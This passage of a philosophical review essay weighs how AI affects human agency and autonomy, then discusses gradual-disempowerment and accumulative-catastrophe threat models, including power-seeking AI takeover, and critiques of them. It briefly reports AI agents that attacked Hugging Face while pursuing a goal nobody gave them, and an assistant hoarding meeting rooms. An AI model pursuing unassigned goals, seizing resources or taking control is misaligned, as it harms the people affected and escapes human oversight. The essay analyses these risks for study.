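People can delegate decisions without losing agency, as they do when they hire an accountant. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn and every touch of the brakes. She sets the destination and the limits, and the car works out the rest. Although she has less control over the steering, she has more control over where she spends her evening.

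This works because few passengers care how the car gets there. In other cases, the means matter as much as the end. Bumble, a dating app, has explored having users' chatbots "date" each other to find out which people are compatible. A man who says "find me someone I'll be happy with" has set a goal, but most of what he has delegated is working out what would make him happy, which he would otherwise do partly by going on some bad dates. A reasonable rule is for people to delegate most freely when they are clear about the aim beforehand, could recognise a bad result, and can take the job back.

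By that rule, someone who delegates willingly can keep her autonomy while following nearly all of an assistant's advice. Someone who knows she is bad with money may hand her savings to a system with a better record, check it once a year and give her attention to her children. She has thought about the arrangement and would endorse it. It would be strange to call her less self-governing than a man who picks shares badly because he can't bear to take advice.

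Disabled people provide the clearest cases of gain. A woman who can no longer speak might type with her eyes, at perhaps ten words a minute. A language model that suggests whole sentences lets her join a conversation before the subject changes. Disability activists have long argued that independence means deciding how one lives, with or without help. On that view the model greatly increases her agency, so arguments that count all reliance on AI as a loss are wrong about her case.

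Her case also shows why agency and autonomy need separate names. When typing her own sentence takes a minute and accepting a suggested one takes a second, she may accept "I'm fine, thank you" when she meant something sharper. If this happens often, her family will come to see her as slightly blander than she is. She may well think the system is worth this loss, and its designers could reduce the loss by training the system on her old letters. It would make no sense to protect her by taking the system away.

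People without disabilities gain agency too. Boudreaux thinks his own agency has grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

People have long relied on doctors and lawyers and mostly welcome doing so, which makes this reliance a harder case for critics of AI. Sharma and colleagues accept that a doctor could disempower a patient, because she controls his access to medicines and shapes his understanding of his illness. Whether she does so depends on whether she acts in what he considers his interest. She also influences his decision by choosing which treatments to mention, since he chooses among those.

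People have spent a long time making it safer to depend on human advisers. Doctors train in ethics and can lose their licences, and patients can sue them. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend, which limits a doctor's power to decide which options a patient considers. A patient can also get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere. Asking the same AI assistant again, or another one trained on similar text, is a weaker check.

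But an assistant can also make a patient less dependent on his doctor. He can ask it at midnight what a scan result means, ask the question that embarrasses him, and learn before the appointment about a treatment the doctor hasn't mentioned. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to an assistant's legal advice is often no advice. The comparison with the professions suggests that people can depend heavily on a better-informed adviser and keep their autonomy, provided that the adviser has duties to them and they can turn to someone else. It doesn't show whether relying on AI is harmful.

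### The reply that nobody was ever self-governing

Some philosophers would say that this worry rests on a false picture of how people form their values. On *relational* accounts of autonomy, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar helped to develop, nobody forms values alone. People get their language, their tastes and often their religion from others, and children learn to weigh reasons by doing it with other people. Newspaper editors, careers advisers and relatives were also shortlisting people's options long before computers were. The man who now asks an assistant about his weekend may previously have left the planning to his wife.

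This is a good objection to Krook, who defines autonomy as deciding the course of one's life without external control. By that definition, no one has any autonomy for AI to take away. It is also a good objection to stories that begin with a person who thinks everything through unaided.

Relational philosophers can still hold that some forms of dependence are better than others. They have paid particular attention to oppression, where people come to accept norms that harm them, so they have good reason to distinguish relationships that help people think for themselves from ones that prevent it. In their view, the effect of AI depends on which human influences it replaces and how it compares with them.

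An AI assistant is in some ways better than a human adviser. It is patient and doesn't sulk if the user ignores its advice, and a teenager with a domineering father may badly need advice from elsewhere. But AI could reduce the variety of advice people get. A person's parents, friends and colleagues want different things for her and contradict one another, which gives her room to make up her own mind. If they all consult the same few models before they advise her, she will have less room to do so.

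Asking someone for advice also affects the person asked. Mackenzie thinks that autonomy includes regarding oneself as entitled to decide, and that this depends partly on whether other people treat one as a competent judge. One way they do so is by asking for advice. When a woman's sister calls to ask whether to leave her job, the woman learns that her judgement counts. If the sister asks an AI assistant instead, she may get better advice, but the woman does not learn this. A study of the sister's conversation with the assistant would not detect that loss, because the woman took no part in the conversation.

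## Gradual change as a route to catastrophe

Some writers think gradual change could itself end in catastrophe, so nobody has to choose which of the two to worry about. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction and permanent disempowerment has reason to watch how AI changes workplaces, governments and public debate.

### Damage that adds up

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event would cause it. For example, a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal might seize the world's factories and power grids. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions would weaken society over years, until another event triggered a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

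| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems of different kinds, each doing local damage |
| Spread | Fast, through almost everything society depends on | Selective, from one group of institutions to others connected with it |
| Final collapse | Begins at once and accelerates | Comes after disruptions have reinforced one another and worn down society's ability to correct itself |

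Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is not.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a society can absorb any shock no larger than its resilience, which starts at 10. A banking crisis of size 4 does only passing damage. AI then begins to cause disruptions that cost 0.8 points of resilience a year, while repairs restore 0.3, for a net loss of 0.5. After thirteen years, resilience is

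10 − 13 × 0.5 = 3.5

and the same banking crisis now breaks the society. An inquiry into the collapse would probably blame the bankers, although an identical crisis had done little harm thirteen years earlier.

If repairs restored 0.8 points a year, resilience would stay at 10 however long the disruptions went on. Supporters of the hypothesis therefore have to show both that AI causes a lot of disruption and that societies repair the damage more slowly than it occurs. Nobody has measured either rate.

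Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who know they are being watched censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. People no longer trust one another or their governments, so efforts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

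The collapse is the weakest part of the scenario. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the attack in the scenario leaves billions of people without power. Van der Merwe's $100 billion blackout affected only about 100 million. An attack on the larger scale might devastate even a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the preceding years of damage contributed to the collapse. A shock that societies have survived before, such as a banking crisis, would have illustrated the hypothesis better.

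Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a collapse in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further than Rome's, but not to expect it to be permanent. The same connections also help with recovery, and in the pandemic they allowed scientists in several countries to produce vaccines within about a year. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker and much more plausible version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated damage leads to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

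The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions, so the hypothesis is of little use. Kasirzadeh replies that real societies are complicated, and that a model which reflects this is more realistic than a story about one runaway machine. Researchers could look for critical thresholds and early warning signs, and test their ideas in simulations. This is a fair defence of the research, but until someone has found such a threshold, we can't tell how resilient a society is, and supporters could count almost any bad year as evidence for the hypothesis.

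### Harms that make other harms worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail why repair might fall behind. He argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which together could do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This combined damage could cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one.

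The argument depends mostly on how the harms interact, because Bales thinks some of them would reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Rising inequality can create a group of frustrated people who want to overthrow the elite, and the conflict weakens the state. Emergencies use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals, and a series of them leaves people too tired to respond. Rich people can escape many of the effects by paying for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. In the resilience example, all of these would reduce the 0.3 points a year that repairs restore.

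Bales describes three ways such a "polycrisis" could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme and lasting power. Competing groups might hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is in control any more. Or power-seeking AI systems might take over, which would be easier in a society that has already given them a lot of power and is too disorganised to resist. A takeover is a decisive event in Kasirzadeh's sense, but years of accumulated damage could determine whether it succeeds, so a single catastrophe can fit both of her hypotheses.

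Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate, and compares his method to the way NASA considers how a space mission could fail. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, but accepts in a footnote that harms can also reduce one another, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. His method is a sensible way to identify dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

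### Institutions that no longer need people

A society could avoid any such collapse and still lose control of its future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims about how this might happen:

1. Economies, states and other large systems shape people's lives and, for now, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
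2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can spread to the rest.
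6. If they all drift away from what people want, humans will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies human preferences. People can align it explicitly through voting, strikes and boycotts, while implicit alignment needs no such effort. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has to educate its people and keep them reasonably healthy, even if it doesn't care about them. A dictator needs human police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. "The states need citizens," Kulveit says in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*. He and his colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

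Their evidence for the economy is that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. (These figures overlap because the first measures who receives the country's income and the second how the country spends it.) The American economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, workers earn less and have less to spend, so people lose influence as producers and as customers.

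Competition could bring this about without anyone wanting it. CBS News gives the hypothetical example of a woman who runs a hammer company. She has known her workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone, but a competitor replaces its staff with robots, and most customers buy the cheapest hammer. She has to do the same or close. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them even more attractive. Wages may also be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model the paper adapts from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

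Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment if people lose influence but remain well off, and *absolute* disempowerment if they also lose the ability to meet their basic needs and protect their freedom.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of economic activity | People can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy |
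| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture made mostly by AI | People can't understand the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | Services are good and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat |

People can become richer and less powerful at the same time. Suppose workers receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, so at unchanged prices they can buy two thirds more than before. But 90% of the economy's income now goes to others. If those others also want land, and its price rises tenfold, the workers can afford only a sixth as much land as before. Their relative loss of economic power then becomes an absolute loss in what they can buy of anything that AI can't make more plentiful.

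Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare such a state to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil and need little from their citizens.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably but have very little say in how they are governed, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway is an exception, as it has a lot of oil and is thoroughly democratic. But it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and its government still taxes wages. These examples suggest that a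 state can safely ignore citizens it doesn't need, though it may not always do so.

Two other papers from 2025 put the economic argument into equations. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to humans, and concludes that this power falls to zero once AGI does all the work, which follows directly from the definition. The paper also assumes, rather than derives, that wages fall exponentially along the way. And the measure leaves out income from property, so a family living comfortably on dividends would count as having no economic power.

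*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula relating output to inputs such as labour and capital. In its model, wages fall as AGI becomes more productive relative to people, and wealth goes to a small elite if few people own the AGI. Both papers make the argument more precise, but neither provides evidence that the economy will behave this way.

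Spreading ownership more widely might help, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would be enough. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Would people let it happen?

The hammer company's former employees would probably resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In his view, their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also have feedback that slows or reverses a change.

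How people interpret what is happening to them affects what happens next. A sound bank, for example, can fail because its customers believe it will. People also organise against new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union's protections for workers might cushion job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, so Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

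He thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could even cause an upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a *social singularity*. If so, people frightened by a prediction of disempowerment might prevent it, making the prediction false even though the danger was real.

Jedlička overstates the point about feedback. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and a footnote mentions stabilising feedback that may eventually fail to contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop unrest before it had any effect. Jedlička's criticism is fairer of the 2040 scenario, where riots only deepen the crisis and lead to no reforms.

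His historical examples also partly support the people he criticises. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed them, which is the kind of leverage Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The textile workers had less leverage, and the government sent soldiers against them. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when people have the most leverage, though the reasons to resist are also least obvious then.

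In the resilience example, suppose people become alarmed once resilience has fallen from 10 to 6, which takes eight years. They then have four years to stop the decline before a shock of 4 could break the society. If resilience falls by one point a year instead, they become alarmed after four years and have only two years to stop it. Much of the disagreement between Jedlička and the people he criticises is thus about whether reform can keep up with the decline. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

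If Jedlička is right about resistance, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but a violent struggle over AI is more likely, and that could be catastrophic too. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs, and he expects that some of it could be violent. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval.

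### Would well-behaved AI prevent it?

Other critics think the problem would largely disappear if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. A good assistant could warn users that people like them were losing influence, or bargain and campaign on their behalf. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that everyone could lose power even after researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment. But it guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks the solution is *corrigibility*, which roughly means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

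At the other extreme, Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. All these numbers are personal guesses.

A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. An excellent assistant might warn the head of the hammer company that ordinary people will lose their power if every firm fires its staff. But it would also have to tell her that she will go bankrupt if she alone keeps hers. Even if her robots are perfectly corrigible, she can't afford to switch them off. She needs a law or an agreement that also binds her competitors. AI could help people negotiate one, which is a point in favour of the critics, but companies that profit from automation could also use AI to lobby against it.

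Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. But a delegate that serves one person well may harm others. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a manager's scheduling assistant does its job by repeatedly reserving the few available meeting rooms, but her colleagues lose influence because they find it harder to organise their own work. The effect could be much larger if a mining company had ten thousand capable agents and the village next to the mine had one.

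Assistants that serve their users well would therefore protect people in general only if access to them were fairly equal. Otherwise, a few people would keep control while everyone else lost it. The critics may be right that this is more likely than all of humanity losing control, but the difference would be small for most people.

### Causing a catastrophe or being one

People who call gradual change an existential risk may mean that it *causes* a catastrophe, for example by leaving a society too weak to survive a shock. Or they may mean that it *is* a catastrophe, because a humanity that has permanently lost its influence has already lost its future, even if nothing collapses. A more modest view is that gradual change is grave but not existential. Suppose AI-run agencies govern a country for forty years before a reform movement restores its citizens' power. Humanity's future would be intact,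 but two generations would have lived without a real say in how they were governed.

The claim that gradual change causes catastrophes needs different evidence from the claim that a stable, comfortable loss of control is itself a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh makes the first claim, which would be supported by evidence that governments were recovering from each crisis more slowly than from the last. That evidence would not help decide the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues make. They add that such a loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction.

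In an imaginary case, humanity loses control but nothing else goes wrong. In 2150, nine billion people are healthy, rich and content. They raise children, climb mountains and write poetry. AI systems run the companies, courts and laboratories, and decide how to use humanity's enormous wealth. People still hold elections, but the results change nothing.

Whether they could take back control is crucial. Sienicki and Sienicki count surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. If the nine billion could recover their power at the next election but choose not to, they have delegated their decisions, and there is no catastrophe. Suppose instead that they can never recover it.

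Bostrom's definition concerns the worthwhile future open to intelligent life that began on Earth, and AI systems built by people could count as such life. If they are conscious and create a magnificent civilisation, they are achieving that future, even though they are not human. If they fill the galaxy with machines doing pointless calculations, most of that future has been lost, however happy the nine billion are. Bostrom has described a thriving economy with nobody conscious in it as a "Disneyland with no children". Under his definition, the answer therefore depends mainly on what the AI systems do with the future, rather than on who is in charge.

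On Ord's definition, the question is whether humanity has lost its long-term potential. AI systems could fulfil that potential for people if it consists of good lives and great achievements, but it is lost if it includes people's freedom to choose their own future. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord in support of the second reading. They hold that losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fell. Bales instead thinks humanity's potential would be lost if AI control led to barely tolerable lives, or to a future much worse than people could otherwise have had. On his account, the contented case is a catastrophe only if a much better future was available.

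Settling the case under either definition requires a premise about how much it matters that people decide for themselves. An autumn 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, defends such a premise. The writer compares people in this kind of future to passengers in a very nice car who can't control where it goes. He reports that many people in technology regard this future as inevitable, though few say so openly, and he rejects it. He argues that people should not lose their standing because a machine has better judgement, just as a citizen doesn't lose his because a neighbour has better judgement.

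This is a good reason for people to keep a say in their future. It doesn't show that losing that say would be comparable to extinction, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. A more practical worry is that nobody in 2150 could correct a mistake. If the AI systems' aims began to change in 2300, people would have no way to respond. This makes their situation extremely risky, but it doesn't mean the catastrophe has already happened.

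The contented case is therefore an existential catastrophe on some but not all views of what makes a future valuable. It could be very grave even if it isn't one. Suppose self-government accounts for 5% of what makes people's lives worth living. Losing it would be as bad for the people alive at the time as a 5% chance that they all die, by the arithmetic used earlier to compare slow harms with extinction. Each later generation would suffer the same loss.

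### Institutions and everyday life

These theories overlap only partly with the worries about perception, habit and judgement behind the reconfiguration-first view. In one imaginary country, nobody uses an AI assistant at home, but AI runs the firms, the tax office and the army. By Kulveit and colleagues' account, the people there are losing their power, even though their skills and habits haven't changed. In another country, everyone asks an assistant about everything, but people still do the work, pay the taxes and serve as soldiers. Their lives have changed as in the twenty-year case, but the state depends on them as much as ever.

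Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, describe a link between the two problems. If AI pushes people out of important institutions, they have fewer ways to act on their values. The researchers expect that people will have to compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete directly with AI agents.

The two sets of worries overlap most in culture and skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions and advisers to take over roles that friends, colleagues and therapists now fill, and AI to influence which ideas spread. Bales mentions deskilling as one reason people might fail to regain control. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that once people lose their skills, there may be nobody who can fix an AI system when it goes wrong. In the resilience example, a population that was worse at noticing and solving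 problems would repair less damage each year. But nobody has shown how lower exam scores or fewer apologies would lead to a society that can't recover from a shock.

Even where they overlap, the theories give different reasons for caring about everyday life. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, good judgement matters because people need it to keep control of their institutions. If some better design could keep people in charge without it, that argument would give no reason to mind that the young people in the twenty-year case have never written a letter by themselves. Eisikovits would still mind, because he thinks making judgements is part of living a human life.

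## The argument for putting gradual change first

Eisikovits's reason for minding belongs to a larger case for the reconfiguration-first view, which has five premises:

1. The change is already under way, while catastrophe is conjecture.
2. It reaches nearly everyone.
3. It weakens the capacities people need to judge and respond to every other risk.
4. It raises no alarm, because each step is convenient and people choose it.
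5. What people lose has a worth that figures for welfare and deaths leave out.

These premises come from several writers, who disagree about what AI is. Eisikovits wrote in 2023 that AI was eroding judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking. People get worse at judgement when they leave decisions about hiring, lending or what to watch to algorithms. Recommendation engines replace chance encounters with prediction. And if ChatGPT ends writing assignments at universities, teachers lose an important way of teaching critical thinking.

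Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who once worked for Google as an AI ethicist, compares AI to a mirror in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). She told Nautilus that a language model reflects human thinking without doing any, just as a face in a bathroom mirror has no warmth or depth. Because the model learned from records of the past, she told New Humanist, people who let it plan their future will stay on the paths they are already on. She doesn't mind people handing over mundane decisions, but she objects to letting AI decide who goes to jail, gets medical treatment or dies in a war. People acquire virtues by practising them, and she calls the loss of that practice "moral deskilling", a term quoted in *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, Comment's review of her book.

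In *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (2026), the economist Dani Rodrik called the displacement of human thought a greater risk than the loss of jobs. Later that year, in *The Five Stages of AI Grief* (Social Europe, November 2026), he described giving up his belief that people would supply the ideas and AI would carry them out. He had asked his chatbot to advise the US president on an imaginary shortage of home carers. It produced a costed technical memo and, without being asked, a political strategy for selling the plan. When he asked for bolder ideas, it suggested drafting young people into a corps to look after the old. It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh. Rodrik now fears that people who delegate intellectual work will lose the understanding that comes from doing it.

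Vallor thinks it is dangerous to rely on AI because it can't think, while Rodrik worries because it does intellectual work so well. If assistants become more original, Vallor has less reason to fear endless repetition of the past, but Rodrik has more reason to worry. Eisikovits's argument about judgement holds either way, since it requires only that people stop practising it.

### Is catastrophe the only conjecture?

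Eisikovits contrasted AI with COVID-19, which had killed almost 7 million people, and with the atomic bombs, which probably killed more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He called scenarios of AI catastrophe science fiction, partly because they require AI to plan intermediate goals, which it was far from being able to do. Vallor agrees that people exaggerate the danger. According to Story's *Review of The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor traces fears of an AI takeover to colonial anxieties about domination.

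A fear with an embarrassing origin can still be correct, and later events have weakened the claim about planning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 chose and pursued an intermediate goal that nobody had given them. Even before that attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) listed cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the AI risks with robust evidence. It added that the evidence on risks from future capabilities still came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

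The evidence of lasting gradual change is also weak. Most of the experiments on flattery, persuasion and skill lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. A study by Gerlich found that frequent users of AI did worse on critical thinking, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it surveyed people only once and relied on them to report their own AI use. People who already found critical thinking hard may have used AI more. Liu and colleagues, who think sustained use could erode people's abilities, acknowledge there is little evidence about how this "boiling frog" scenario would play out for individuals.

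The premise is therefore true of the use of AI, which is clearly under way, but not of the loss that is supposed to follow. People on both sides have seen what might be an early stage of the harm they worry about, and are guessing about the rest.

### Wide but possibly shallow

The claim that the change reaches nearly everyone is an exaggeration in 2026, when most American firms still don't report using AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that adoption varies between countries, so the risks may too. But the claim could easily become true within a decade.

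Even then, a change that affects everyone can hardly matter to any of them. Suppose AI took away 0.01% of what makes life worth living from every person alive. By the earlier arithmetic, which counts only people alive today, this would be as bad as a 0.01% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction, 0.38%, is 38 times higher, and it is one of the lowest from informed people. Supporters of the premise therefore have to show that the change would affect everyone and that each person would lose a lot.

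The change may be deep for some people and negligible for others. Vallor thinks being known by another person, such as a teacher or a carer, is becoming a luxury, and everyone else gets AI as a substitute. The reviewer in *Comment* expects a sharp division between people who can pay for human company and those who have to deal with computers. If that is right, a widower whose only regular visitor used to be a care worker could lose a great deal, while a lawyer who uses an AI assistant to sort her email could lose almost nothing. This would be a serious injustice, but a different problem from a change in how everyone lives.

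### Alarms about earlier technologies

Gradual change does alarm some people. Professors write essays about it, and Vallor told Nautilus that many artists and writers now hate AI. The claim that it raises no alarm is more plausible if it refers to the measures that organisations use to judge their own work. Social Europe's *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* argues that ministries and courts track their output, which AI maintains, so none of their figures would fall as their staff forgot how to do the work.

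Individuals have a similar problem, because each decision to delegate can be sensible even when the combined result isn't. Cosmos Institute's *A World Unobserved* uses satellite navigation as an example. A driver who follows it arrives sooner every time, but after some years she has no mental map of the city. The essay presents this as little cause for regret, and endorses the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances as people can do more things without thinking about them. People also don't always choose to delegate. Vallor stresses that institutions take decisions away from people by replacing them with AI, as when an employer replaces a clerk.

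Earlier technologies that drew similar warnings have a mixed record, although a sceptic may say they turned out fine.

Critics in the late eighteenth century warned that novels would make young readers idle and immoral. Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1775 for fear that readers would copy the hero's suicide. The general warning was wrong, and adults now worry that the young read too little. The fear of imitation was more reasonable. There was never good evidence of a wave of suicides among Goethe's readers, but in 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page.

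People feared that television would dull children's minds and keep adults from public life. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that got television at different times. They reported in 2008 that an extra year of television before school age had, if anything, slightly raised children's later test scores. But Gentzkow had found in 2006 that television reduced election turnout, and that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall since the 1950s. He thought this was mainly because people had switched from newspapers and radio, which covered more politics.

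Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that, despite fears that calculators would destroy arithmetic, pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold pupils back.

The critics were mostly wrong when they predicted general ruin, but they were sometimes right about a particular effect. Nobody could have known in advance which predictions would prove correct. The effects of television became clear only decades later, and only because some cities had got it years before others. That kind of comparison will be harder with ChatGPT, which became available across much of the world almost at once.

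Story draws a more hopeful lesson from photography. Arthur Conan Doyle believed the Cottingley photographs showed real fairies, but people have since learned what a photograph can and can't prove. Story expects them to learn the same about language models. This is a good answer to the worry that people will mistake a chatbot for a person, but a weaker one to the worry about deskilling, which doesn't depend on confusion. A student who understands exactly how a language model works may still not learn to write if they rely on it.

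People can also take back an activity that a machine has nearly replaced. Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, borrows an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who described how home cooking revived after the microwave oven and became a cherished creative and social practice. But microwaved dinners taste worse than home-cooked ones, which gives people a reason to cook again. If an AI assistant writes better letters than its user does, their quality gives her no similar reason to go back to writing her own.

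The main reply to the sceptic is that AI replaces judgement itself. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) accepts that earlier aids often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work rather than get worse at it. A pupil with a calculator, for instance, still has to decide what to multiply. But generative AI increasingly explains, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do, so the person may not have a more demanding task to move on to. Rodrik's story illustrates this, because each time he settled on a part of the work that would remain his, he found that the chatbot could do that too.

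This is a good reason not to assume that AI will be as harmless as the calculator was, but it isn't evidence that AI will be worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves the question of whether AI causes lasting dependence to long-term studies.

### Who decides what counts as a loss?

According to Eisikovits, people will survive the losses he describes, but their way of life will be impoverished. Vallor sees a threat to "the existential significance of human life", because AI and the stories told about it undermine people's sense of themselves as free and responsible. She objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A father playing with his daughter isn't looking for the most efficient solution, so a count of completed tasks doesn't measure what is good about their play.

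Philosophers have long debated whether such things matter apart from how they make people feel. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. This supports the premise, because a life full of pleasant feelings could still lack something important. But when Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, about half wanted to stay. Some of the reluctance may be attachment to the life people already have, and people who grow up with AI will be attached to a different life.

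One objection is that acting on this premise is paternalistic. If a man likes having an assistant plan his holidays and write his speeches, and harms nobody, it isn't obvious that others should stop him. Rodrik answers that people can restrain themselves. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which improve results now and cause harm later, and cites Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

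Odysseus wasn't being paternalistic when he restrained himself, but he also stopped his crew's ears with wax, so they rowed past without hearing the song. A law or a professional rule against some uses of AI would treat most people like the crew. That may be justified, as the ban on doping in sport is, because one athlete's choice to dope puts pressure on all the others. The surveyors who have to use an assistant because their managers allow two hours per report are in much the same position, but the man with the holidays puts no such pressure on anyone.

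Whether a change counts as a loss may depend on whose way of life sets the standard. The losses that Eisikovits and Rodrik describe include student essays, critical thinking and insight from intellectual work, all of which professors are especially likely to value. A man with severe dyslexia may be glad never to write another letter. Someone with a rare hobby in a small village might never meet a fellow enthusiast by chance, but a recommendation engine could introduce him to a hundred within a day.

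The reviewer in Comment agrees with Vallor about the danger but can't tell what standard she uses to measure decline. She describes people as machines that make themselves, an idea she takes from the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. She also cites Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought of people as animals that depend on one another. The reviewer points out that these ideas imply different goals, since AI might help people remake themselves or help them become better at relying on each other. He proposes seeing people as creatures with a Creator, which would give a clear standard only to readers who share his faith.

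The losses may still be real, and neither a count of deaths nor a survey of user satisfaction would measure them. But the premise is only that what is lost has some worth, and ranking the losses above a chance of extinction requires saying how much.

### Judgement as protection against other risks

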